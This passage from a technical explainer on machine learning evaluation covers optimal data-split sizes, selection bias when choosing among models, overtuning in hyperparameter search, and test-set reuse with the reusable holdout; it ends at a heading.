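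$$\sigma^4\left[\frac{d^2+2d}{m^2} + \frac{2}{n}\right].$$

The training term has m² in the denominator, so it shrinks much faster than the test term as the data grow. The sum is smallest when

$$m \approx (d^2+2d)^{1/3}\,N^{2/3}.$$

The training set grows with N but becomes an ever smaller fraction of the data. Larsen and Goutte proved this for the simplest model, a single average, where d = 1. Dubbs (2021) proved it for linear regression on normally distributed inputs, with correction terms that matter at ordinary sizes. For ten predictors, the corrected formula gives a training set of about 2,000 out of 10,000 examples, or about 48,000 out of a million, which leaves about 80% and 95% of the data for testing. Dubbs (2025), in *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression*, finds practically the same split for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients.

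The split here is for estimating how well this kind of model can do, and the final model can still be trained on all the data if that improves it. A linear model with few predictors needs little data to come close to its best performance. In one of Dubbs's tests, on 11,934 records from a naval propulsion plant with 16 predictors, the formula put 24% of the data in the training set, and the average test error was only 0.4% higher than with 75%. On 372 property sales with 107 predictors, the formula put 89% in the training set, and training on half of the records instead made the test error nearly four times as large.

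Larsen and Goutte got a different answer for k-fold cross-validation, where leaving out one example at a time was best by the same criterion at every N. Each example is used for testing once whatever the fold size, so smaller folds leave more data for training without reducing the amount of test data.

Some recent work on scarce labels has a similar aim. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, want to estimate an average human answer, such as the mean rating of a product, from a few human labels and a language model that can rate any number of products cheaply. They fine-tune the model on m of the N labelled examples, and use the rest to measure its average error and subtract it. If the variance of the model's errors follows a learning curve, the variance of the final estimate is about

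$$\frac{a\,m^{-\alpha} + b}{N - m}.$$

With no floor (b = 0), the best share for fine-tuning is α/(α + 1) at every N, which is 23% for α = 0.3. If the floor is above zero, the best share shrinks towards zero as N grows, because the model eventually stops improving while each extra label still makes the correction more precise. On wine reviews, the method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than averaging human ratings.

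### The best chosen model

Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, looks for the best size of the validation set. A developer has a series of model classes with more and more parameters, fits one model from each class on the training set, and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. A class with too few parameters can't represent the true pattern, and its best possible error is A(d). A class with many parameters can fit coincidences in the training data. And if the validation set is small, the developer may pick the wrong class. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, Kearns's bound adds up these approximation, estimation and testing errors:

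$$\text{error of the chosen model} \;\leq\; \min_d\left\{A(d) + \sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)N}}\right\} + \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\gamma N}}.$$

A larger γ raises the estimation term and lowers the testing term. To find the balance, Kearns worked through an artificial task in which every input is a number between 0 and 1. The range is cut into s equal segments whose labels alternate between positive and negative, and a model with d parameters can use at most d segments. The best possible error A(d) falls in a straight line as d grows, and reaches zero at d = s. If the training set has at least 4s examples, the bound is lowest at d = s, where only the two square roots remain. Setting their derivative with respect to γ to zero gives

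$$\gamma = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{\log_2 N}{s}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number s measures the target's complexity. With 10,000 examples, the best validation share is 52% for s = 10, 34% for s = 100 and 19% for s = 1,000. A more complex target needs more training data, which leaves less for validation.

Kearns warns that "any quantitative interpretation of this expression is meaningless", because the derivation sets all the unknown constants to 1. His simulations used 5,000 examples with 30% of the labels flipped at random, and averaged ten trials at each split. At s = 100 the formula gives 33%, but a validation share near 10% gave the best results, and 50% was clearly worse. At s = 10, any share between 10% and 50% did about equally well. A share of about 10% was nearly optimal for all three values of s that Kearns tried (10, 100 and 500). The task has a single input and there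 were few trials, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about real problems. The finding that the split matters little when the target is simple is more likely to carry over, since it also appeared in Kearns's calculations for other kinds of target. Andrew Ng, who later recommended the 98:1:1 split for a million examples, wrote the program for these simulations.

Developers also use a validation set for early stopping, which means ending training before the network starts to fit coincidences and its error on new data rises. Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, calculated how much data this deserves when examples greatly outnumber parameters and some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true pattern exactly. Their measure of error is log loss. With early stopping, the average excess over the lowest possible loss is

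$$\frac{2d-1}{4(1-\gamma)N} + \frac{1}{4\gamma N}.$$

The minimum is at γ = 1/(1 + √(2d − 1)), or about 1/√(2d) when d is large. For a network with 100 parameters, the best fraction to hold out is therefore about 7%.

Even at that best share, the excess loss is about 14% higher than if the network had trained on all the examples without stopping early. Stopping at the perfect moment would lower the excess loss only as much as having half a parameter fewer, and holding out the validation examples raises it by more than that. In simulations of a network with 108 parameters, training to the end on all the examples was best once there were more than 30 examples per parameter, or about 3,200 in total.

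Below about 30 examples per parameter, early stopping helped a great deal. *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1997), the longer version of the work, reports that the results hardly depended on the split in the middle range, between about one and 30 examples per parameter. When there are about as many examples as parameters, or fewer, Amari and colleagues advise against a single split because it wastes scarce data. They suggest k-fold cross-validation or a penalty on complexity instead. Most large networks today have far fewer than 30 independent examples per parameter, so the advice to do without a validation set above that ratio rarely applies to them. The 7% formula doesn't strictly apply to them either, although Amari and colleagues offer it as a rough guide in the middle range.

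The best fraction to hold out can depend on whether the goal is to learn the structure of a signal or to forecast it. Larsen and Goutte had a program choose how many past values to use in predicting a signal that depended on the last ten. The program tried 8 to 14 past values on 10,000 artificial datasets of each size. With small validation shares, it predicted better but often selected too many past values. With large shares, it selected smaller models, which predicted worse.

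### Low error and a steady estimate together

Joseph looks for a split that gives a low test error and little variation in it. The criterion is the average of the squared test error, E(Ê²), which equals the square of the average test error plus its variance. For linear regression on a large dataset, when the true relationship really is linear in the d features, it comes to

$$E(\hat{E}^2) \approx \sigma^4\left[1 + \frac{2d}{(1-\gamma)N} + \frac{2}{\gamma N}\right].$$

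Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − γ)/γ = √d, so the training and test sets should be in the ratio √d : 1, and

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}+1}.$$

Under the rule, a model with one parameter should have half of the data for testing, one with four parameters a third, and one with 16 a fifth. The share falls to 10% at 81 parameters and 1% at 9,801. Applying the rule twice for 16 parameters gives a training, validation and test split of 64:16:20, the same as the conventional one. Joseph checked the formula by simulation with one, four and nine parameters. The minimum was close to the predicted share each time, even with only ten examples in the one-parameter case.

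Because d is unknown for real data, Joseph suggests estimating it by adding squares and products of the predictors, choosing among these features with a standard selection method, and counting the ones kept. For a dataset on the strength of concrete, this gives 41 features and a test share of 13.5%, which Joseph rounds down to 10% because the true relationship may be more complicated. When Joseph compared four kinds of model on these data, the same one ranked first with 90:10 and 50:50 splits, but two of the others swapped ranks.

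Joseph expects the analyst to refit the winning model on all the data, so the criterion overstates the loss from holding examples out. Using a neural network's raw parameter count for d also makes the held-out set absurdly small. With a billion parameters, the formula holds out 0.003% of the data. From 10 million examples that is 316, enough to measure a 10% error rate only to within ±3.3 points. Joseph replies that such networks are heavily constrained in training, so the effective number of parameters could be small, but he gives no way to calculate it.

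McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, use a similar criterion without assuming a linear relationship. They estimate the learning curve from leave-one-out, five-fold and two-fold cross-validation. To the loss at each test size n they add its variance, which for symmetric errors is about 4σ²/n times the loss (after subtracting the noise). They then choose the n with the smallest sum. On 4,177 records of abalone (a shellfish whose age the model predicts), this is what they got:

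| Assumed noise σ² | Best test size, linear regression | Best test size, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 221 (5.3%) | 143 (3.4%) |
| 0.1 | 473 (11.3%) | 260 (6.2%) |
| 1 | 951 (22.8%) | 450 (10.8%) |

The random forest learns more slowly, so it needs more of the data for training. Across five datasets and both models, most of the best test sizes corresponded to between 4 and 20 folds. The method's weak point is that it needs σ², which researchers rarely know. McAlinn and Takanashi note that a stronger dislike of uncertainty has the same effect in the formula as a larger σ², so researchers must judge how much uncertainty to accept before the method can give a test size. The number of folds can affect scientific conclusions. In their analysis of cancer mutations, the prediction error was nearly the same for every number of folds, but three mutational patterns counted as reliably present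 with five folds and not with two.

### What happens as the data grow

The table gives the best shares for a model with 100 parameters, or in Kearns's case a target of complexity 100.

| Derivation | Role of the held-out data | N = 10,000 | N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afendras and Markatou | estimate error over many splits | 50% | 50% |
| Dubbs | estimate error with one split | 42% | 81% |
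| Kearns | choose a model | 34% | 37% |
| Amari and colleagues | decide when to stop training | 7% | 7% |
| Joseph | estimate error, with a good model | 9% | 9% |

At both sizes, Amari and colleagues would prefer no validation set, since the examples outnumber the parameters by more than 30 to 1. None of the shares falls as N grows, and two of them rise. Whether a share rises depends on how fast two penalties shrink, one for a small training set and one for a small held-out set. In Joseph's formula and in that of Amari and colleagues, both penalties are proportional to 1/N, so N cancels. In Kearns's, both are proportional to 1/√N, apart from a logarithm that makes the share rise slowly. In Dubbs's, the training penalty shrinks faster than the test penalty, so the test set ends up with most of the data.

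A poor choice of fraction matters less as N grows. By Joseph's criterion, a linear model with 16 parameters should have a 20% test set. Holding out 1% instead raises the criterion by about 17% with 1,000 examples but only 0.02% with a million. In Larsen and Goutte's simulations, the curves also flattened as N grew, until a wide range of splits was almost equally good. The share needed for a fixed precision falls too, because the number of test examples required doesn't depend on N.

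None of these formulas gives 98:1:1 as the optimal split for a simple model on plentiful data, but that split is harmless, as is 80:20.

### Models that learn slowly

These formulas assume that the reducible error shrinks quickly as training data accumulate, but this assumption often fails for large models. In linear regression, the reducible error is proportional to 1/m, but on the power-law curves that researchers have fitted to neural networks and other flexible models, it usually falls more slowly. When the training penalty shrinks more slowly than the test penalty, N no longer cancels, and the best fraction to hold out falls as the dataset grows.

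*On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) studies how to split data for conformal prediction, a method of putting a reliable range around each prediction. The developer trains a model on part of the data, records the size of its errors on the rest (the calibration set), and takes roughly the 90th percentile of those errors as the margin. If new examples come from the same source, at least 90% of the true values will fall within the range. The paper looks for the split that makes the range as short as possible on average. A poor model lengthens the range, and so does a small calibration set, by an amount inversely proportional to its size.

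For linear regression, the best training and calibration sets grow in proportion, and in simulations an equal split gave the shortest ranges. For kernel regression, which predicts by averaging nearby examples, the error falls more slowly as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, the best training set grows as the calibration set to the power 9/4. Das and colleagues found that the best training share was about 75% with 300 examples, and the theory predicted 91% with 2,000, which agreed closely with their simulations. For neural networks it predicted 93%, but this result is less certain because theory provides only an upper limit on how slowly the error falls. If the kernel relationship held up to a million examples, the calibration set would be about 0.3% of the data, or some 3,000 examples.

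The best split still depends heavily on the criterion, even within one paper. If the aim is to minimise the mean squared error of the range's length, which also counts how much the length varies between datasets, the best training set for linear regression grows only as the square root of the calibration set's size, so nearly all the data go to calibration.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier's error rate. Consider again the team with a million examples, whose model would have a 10% error rate if trained on all of them, half of it reducible, with an exponent of 0.3. Joseph's criterion, the squared error rate plus its variance, is lowest when

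$$\gamma \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-e}{2\beta\rho N}},$$

where ρ is the reducible part of the error. As N grows, ρ shrinks only as N^(−0.3), so the best share has to fall. A team that adds one standard error to the error rate, instead of adding variance to its square, gets a larger share, but that also falls:

| All examples (N) | Best share, squared error rate plus variance | Best share, error rate plus one standard error |
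|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.55% | 4.5% |
| 100 million | 0.11% | 2.1% |

Ng's 1% for a test set lies between the two results for a million examples. These results support it better than the older formulas do, because they reflect the property that Ng's argument relies on, that large neural networks keep improving with more data. But the columns differ by a factor of eight only because they weigh a slightly worse model against a slightly less certain measurement differently, and no formula can settle how a team should weigh them. Ng avoids the problem by fixing the precision first and using the rest of the data for training. This order makes sense when data are plentiful, because a team usually knows how precise a measurement it needs long before it knows the exponent of its learning curve.

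## How much does picking the best model on the validation set inflate its score?

The email provider's developers chose the filter with the lowest validation error out of four. Its error was 2.4% on the validation set and 2.7% on the test set. The 0.3-point gap could easily be chance, but it is in the expected direction, since a filter is more likely to be chosen if its validation error is low by luck.

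Suppose that all four filters have a true error of 2.7%. On 1,000 validation messages, each filter's measured error has a standard error of 0.51 points. If these measured errors are independent, the lowest of the four is on average 1.03 standard errors, or 0.53 points, below the true value. The developers would expect an error of about 2.2% but get 2.7%, and this difference is the selection bias.

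The calculation assumes that the developers fixed their candidate models before seeing any scores. Building new models in response to earlier scores can inflate the result further.

### How the inflation grows with the number of models

For k equally good models with independent luck, the average inflation is the expected maximum of k draws from a bell curve, multiplied by the standard error σ. This maximum has no simple exact formula, but it has a simple upper limit, which *Following Professor Michael Jordan's Advice* (2017) derives in a few lines. Let Z₁, …, Z_k be the models' luck. For any λ > 0,

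$$e^{\lambda E[\max Z_i]} \leq E\left[e^{\lambda \max Z_i}\right] \leq \sum_{i=1}^{k} E\left[e^{\lambda Z_i}\right] = k\,e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest of k positive terms with their sum, and the last uses a standard property of the bell curve. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

$$E[\max Z_i] \leq \frac{\ln k}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

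The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). This bound holds even if the random errors in the models' scores are not independent (Nobel, 2023, *Gaussian Extreme Values*). The best score varies no more across validation sets than the most variable single score does (*Gaussian Analysis*, 2025).

The limit is somewhat too high. In a simulation in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, the largest of 4,096 draws averaged 3.63 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 4.08. The table gives the average inflation, in percentage points, for independent models that all have a true error of 10%, at three validation set sizes.

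| Models (k) | Average, in standard errors | Limit √(2 ln k) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.38 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.07 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.37 |

*Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) repeats a warning from Hastie and colleagues that the chosen model's error on the data used to choose it will underestimate its true error, "sometimes substantially". With 100 candidates, the underestimate is nearly a quarter of the true error on 1,000 examples, but few teams would notice it on 100,000.

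The number of candidates matters much less than the number of examples. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the inflation from 2.51 standard errors to 3.85. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a validation set about 2.4 times as large cancels that increase. A team with a million examples would need 24,000 validation examples instead of 10,000, which uses another 1.4% of its data.

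### A guarantee for every model at once

The table shows averages. A team may instead want a margin that covers all its models at the same time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's validation error is off by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²). The chance that at least one of k models is off by that much can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, 2k exp(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to δ, the failure probability that the team will accept, gives the union bound:

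$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.0 for 100 and 2.5 for 10,000. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes 18,445 examples for one model, 41,470 for 100 and 64,496 for 10,000.

These numbers are loose because they rely on Hoeffding's inequality. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the formula allows about 550 models if all their scores must be within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculation with exact binomial probabilities for models that are 75.6% accurate, the average of the 66 models studied, and gets 257,397 models.

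### An inflated number or a worse choice

Picking the best model on a validation set inflates the winner's score and can select a model that is not the best one available. Evaluating the winner on a fresh test set corrects the score but does not fix a poor choice of model.

Suppose the true errors of 100 candidates are normally distributed around 10% with a standard deviation τ of 0.5 points. The best candidate then has a true error of 8.75% on average. If the noise in the validation errors is independent across candidates, with standard error σ, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the selected model's apparent lead over the average candidate is real. That fraction is 22% with 1,000 validation examples and 74% with 10,000.

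| Validation examples | Winner's validation error | Winner's true error | Inflation | Excess over the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.31% | 9.42% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 8.54% | 8.92% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 100,000 | 8.72% | 8.77% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

If the team with 1,000 validation examples tests its winner on fresh data, it will learn that the error is about 9.4%, not 7.3%. But it will still ship a model 0.7 percentage points worse than one it discarded. To avoid that, it needed a larger validation set.

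The union bound limits this harm too. Suppose every model's validation error is within t of its true error. The selected model's true error is then at most t above its validation error, which is no higher than the validation error of the best candidate, the one with the lowest true error. That candidate's validation error is at most t above its true error, so the selected model is at most 2t worse than the best candidate. For 100 models and 10,000 examples, 2t is 4.1 points, far more than the 0.2 points in the example, because the bound covers the worst case.

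Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) proved a related result in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. They showed that choosing a model's complexity on held-out data gives an error that exceeds that of any other selection method by at most the sum of two terms. If a fraction γ of N examples is held out, the first term is large only if the learning curve drops sharply between (1 − γ)N and N training examples. The second shrinks toward zero as more examples are held out. With plentiful data, the curve rarely drops sharply over the last 1% of examples, and 1% is already many examples to hold out.

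### Why similar models inflate the score less

So far we have assumed that the models' luck is independent, as if each had its own validation set. In practice they share one, and they tend to get the same examples wrong. If the validation set happens to contain many easy examples, every model's measured error falls. This shared luck is as likely to be bad as good, so on average only the luck that differs between models inflates the winner's score.

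If the models are equally good and, for any two of them, exactly one is right on a share q of the examples, the σ in the earlier calculation becomes √(q/(2n)), as it did for two training runs of the same method. For models with 10% error and unrelated mistakes, q is 18%, which gives the same inflation as before, 0.75 points for 100 models and 10,000 examples. With the same number of models and examples, the inflation falls to 0.40 points if q is 5% and to 0.18 points if q is 1%.

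Mania and colleagues measured this similarity for every pair of their 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. So q was about 15% instead of 38%, which by the formula above would make the inflation more than a third smaller.

Similarity also raises the number of models that a test set can measure reliably. Using only the average agreement between pairs, Mania and colleagues could guarantee scores to within ±1 point for about four times as many models as when they ignored similarity. They got a far higher figure, about 100 million, by assuming that every model gets some easy images right and that mistakes on the rest are independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, which supports the first assumption, but they were also all wrong on 4.7%, which would almost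 never happen if their mistakes were independent. Mania and colleagues expect this extra agreement to make the true number higher still.

Candidates from a single search are more alike than published models. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 networks, 20 randomly chosen candidates had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the images. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 93.8%.

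### An experiment with 36,000 models

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the inflation directly by deliberately tuning on test data. Researchers also select models and report scores on the same data when they use GLUE, a collection of language tasks, because its test labels, like ImageNet's, are not public. For example, the developers of the language model BERT chose the best of several training runs on GLUE's development set and reported its score on that same set.

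The experiment covers five tasks: CIFAR-10, a small artificial task called MNIST-1D, and three tasks from GLUE (RTE, MRPC and CoLA). For each task there were eight architectures, or model designs, and for each architecture there were 30 runs. Each run went as follows:

1. Draw a training set from the pool of examples with replacement, and divide the examples never drawn equally between a validation set and a test set.
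2. Draw 30 random configurations of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. The random seed was one of them.
3. Train a model with each configuration and score it on both held-out sets.
4. Pick the best model by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy, and subtract the test accuracy of the first from that of the second.

That makes 7,200 models per task and 36,000 in all. The difference in the last step is a fair measure of the inflation because the test examples were not used to choose the model with the best validation score.

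The prediction in the table assumes 30 equally good models whose scores have independent random errors, so the expected inflation is 2.04 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from the size of the test set and the average accuracy of the validation-tuned models on the task.

| Task | Test examples | Inflation, range over eight architectures | Average inflation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
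| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.84 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 2.75 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 3.69 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 4.23 |

On every task, the inflation was between a quarter and a half of the prediction, and it shrank roughly as the prediction did when the test set grew. It was probably smaller than predicted because the models in a run shared many of their mistakes and because the 30 configurations were not equally good, so only a few were likely to score highest. On CIFAR-10, the two rules gave the same test score in 48% of the runs, nearly always because they had picked the same model. On MRPC, the scores matched in only 13% of the runs, and the inflation came closest to the prediction.

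Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images. The test-tuned models no longer had an advantage, averaging 86.12% against 86.16% for the validation-tuned models. Tuning on the test set had therefore inflated their test score without leading to a worse choice of model. Picking the best model on the 2,000 new images gave 86.55%, a gain of about 0.4 points. That is roughly three times the inflation on the 11,040 original test images, in line with the standard error, which is 3.4 times as large.

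Inflation affects a leaderboard's ranking only if it differs between models. Fregonara and colleagues tested this with scores averaged over the 30 runs. When they tuned one architecture on the test set and its seven rivals on the validation set, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. When they tuned all eight on the test set, an architecture overtook a rival in only 2 of the 40. Each time, it passed the one ranked just above it, and the gap had been 0.30 points on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA. The top-ranked architecture did not change on any task. They conclude that researchers can reasonably compare test-tuned results with one another, as long as they say how they tuned.

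These rankings average 30 runs, so they are steadier than most published rankings, which rest on one. Within single runs, tuning everything on the test set changed the order of between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures. Two runs that both tuned on validation data differed in the order of at least twice as many pairs.

Fregonara and colleagues also point out that the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and task. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because variation between runs averages out over many papers, whereas the inflation always favours whoever tuned on the test set.

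The near-uniform inflation also depends on the design, which gave every architecture on a task the same settings to tune and the same 30 attempts. Real competitors differ in both. According to the first table in this section, a team that tries 1,000 independent configurations gets about twice the inflation of one that tries ten.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that a tuning shortcut can bias a comparison even when it is applied to every classifier. Many researchers tuned on the first five of 100 standard splits of a dataset, then used the median settings for all 100. Some test examples had therefore already been used for tuning, and the median settings were also more stable than those from any single split. On 5 of 13 datasets, the shortcut helped one type of classifier significantly more than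 another. It helped most when the tuning method was least reliable, so it hid a weakness that the comparison should reveal.

### When more searching makes the model worse

In the example with 100 candidates of varying quality, trying more of them always helps on average. With 10,000 candidates and 1,000 validation examples, the winner's validation error would fall to 5.9%, which is far too optimistic, but its true error would also fall, from 9.4% to 9.1%. This happens because the extra candidates are as good on average as the earlier ones. A search guided by the validation score may instead move towards settings that happen to suit one small sample.

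Cawley and Talbot showed this on artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and let an optimiser adjust a classifier's settings to lower its cross-validation error. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. In a related experiment with a fixed training set, they compared validation sets of 64 and 256 examples. The larger sets led to settings much closer to the best ones and to fewer bad choices.

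The same thing happened on real data. They compared two versions of a classifier on the 13 datasets, a simple one with a single sensitivity setting for all the input features and a more flexible one with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can imitate the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one.

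During a hyperparameter search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as the amount by which the final incumbent's true error exceeds the lowest true error of any earlier incumbent. Overtuning is zero if every change of incumbent lowered the true error, however inflated the validation scores were.

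They measured overtuning in seven published collections of searches, as a share of the largest improvement that any incumbent had achieved over the first configuration. They left out the 38.5% of searches in which that improvement was negligible. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first configuration. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their searches.

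Schneider and colleagues then analysed 14,400 searches from one collection, each trying 500 random configurations on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Overtuning was more likely in longer searches, though the effect levelled off, and less likely with more data or repeated cross-validation. Going from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. The inflation also fell by 0.026, and the chosen configuration's shortfall against the best one tried fell by 0.010. For accuracy, these reductions would be 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points.

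Those searches came from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). Developers normally score every configuration on the same validation examples, since a paired comparison is more precise. But similar configurations then have similar errors in their scores, so a whole region of poor settings can look good by chance. Nagler and colleagues made these errors less alike by drawing a new split into training and validation data for each configuration. With one 80:20 split per configuration, this gave clearly better final models, as measured by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The models were about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, which takes five times as much training compute.

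In Schneider and colleagues' analysis of the same setting, reshuffling increased the inflation of the winner's validation score by 0.055, but it also brought the winner's true performance 0.006 closer to that of the best configuration tried. A team that chose the procedure with the smaller gap between validation and test scores would therefore have chosen not to reshuffle and ended up with a worse configuration.

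In Nagler and colleagues' theory, reshuffling helps when the differences between configurations are small compared with the noise, and hurts when the scores of neighbouring configurations are strongly correlated. In their experiments, it usually made results worse for log loss on small datasets and made little difference with cross-validation, which already uses every example for validation.

Schneider and colleagues regard overtuning as mainly a problem of small datasets, but a small validation set can cause it even when the dataset is large. With a single split, the largest searches in this collection had 1,000 validation examples. A team that holds out 1% of its data has 10,000 validation examples if it starts with a million, but only 500 if it starts with 50,000.

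## Can a test set still be trusted after years of reuse?

The calculations of selection bias assumed that developers choose all their candidates before they see any scores, but few projects work that way. The email provider's developers score one filter on Monday, like the result, and build Tuesday's filter as a variation on it. Researchers do the same with public benchmarks for years. Building new models in response to earlier scores on the same held-out set is called adaptive reuse.

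The precision formulas assume that the test messages did not influence the filter. But Tuesday's filter depends on Monday's score, and that score depends on which messages are in the test set, so the test messages influence Tuesday's filter even if no developer ever read one.

The union bound has to cover every filter the developers might have built, not just the ones they scored. With 10,000 test messages, a score can take 10,001 values, and in principle the developers could respond to each value with a different filter. The tenth filter depends on nine earlier scores, so it could be any of about 10³⁶ filters. The 95% margin is 1.7 points for ten filters fixed in advance, but 6.6 points for 10³⁶.

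### A good score on random data

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a fair coin, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set, then on the held-out set. The analyst kept attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard error from zero, then predicted each label by a vote among 500 of them.

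No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set. By chance, about 32% of the attributes pass the training check, 32% of those pass the held-out check, and half of those have the same sign in both, which leaves about 500. On the held-out set, each remaining attribute leans towards the right label by about 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum over all 500 therefore has a mean of about 7.6 and a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4. The classifier is right when this sum is above zero, which happens about 63% of the time if the sum follows a bell curve.

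### How many models can a test set serve?

The number of examples needed for a given margin grows like ln k when the developers fix k models in advance, but it can grow much faster with adaptive reuse. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proves that the error of a leaderboard that publishes every score can grow in proportion to √(k/n). This happens because, as in the simulation by Dwork and colleagues, a participant can combine many slightly lucky submissions into one that looks very good.

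The table compares the two cases for a two-class task with coin-flip labels. The "combined guesses" columns give the average inflation when a participant submits k random guesses and then a majority vote of the ones that scored above 50%.

| Models scored (k) | n = 10,000: margin, fixed in advance | n = 10,000: combined guesses | n = 1 million: margin, fixed in advance | n = 1 million: combined guesses |
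|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 0.20 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 21 | 0.25 | 2.2 |

A host who adds noise to the scores can do better, but only up to a point. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) shows that if the answers are accurate, an analyst who asks the right questions can reconstruct nearly the whole hidden sample. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) strengthened this result to nearly the best possible. According to *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024), any method that runs in a feasible time on complex data needs a number of examples that grows at least like √k to answer k questions accurately.

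The known protective methods need about √k/t² examples to keep k adaptively chosen answers within t of the truth, ignoring constants and logarithms. At t = 3 percentage points, a test set of 10,000 could serve about 80 adaptively built models, and a test set of a million about 810,000. Both figures are rough because of the missing constants, but their ratio is more reliable. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the same rule, that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the size of the held-out set. If the models were fixed in advance, 10,000 examples would be enough for 1.6 million of them at the same 3-point margin.

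The √k penalty is a worst case in which the analyst already knows the population and chooses questions to make the answers wrong.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a procedure that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst can use the training set freely. The host of the held-out set picks a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget B.

1. The analyst submits a question, such as the accuracy of a model.
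2. The procedure computes the answer on the training set and on the held-out set, and compares the gap between them with the threshold plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the procedure returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out set roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, the analyst has overfitted. The procedure returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
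5. When the budget reaches zero, the procedure stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out example, a property called differential privacy, even when later questions depend on earlier answers. Questions that don't overfit barely reduce the holdout's reliability, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with n as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n². In the random-data simulation, the reusable holdout correctly showed that the classifier was no better than chance. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

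Suppose an analyst asks 1,000 questions, overfits fewer than ten times, and wants 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 points of the true value. The theorem requires about 69 million held-out examples, while a fresh test set for every question would take only 2.1 million in total. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their simulation used much less noise than the proof requires.

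### The Ladder

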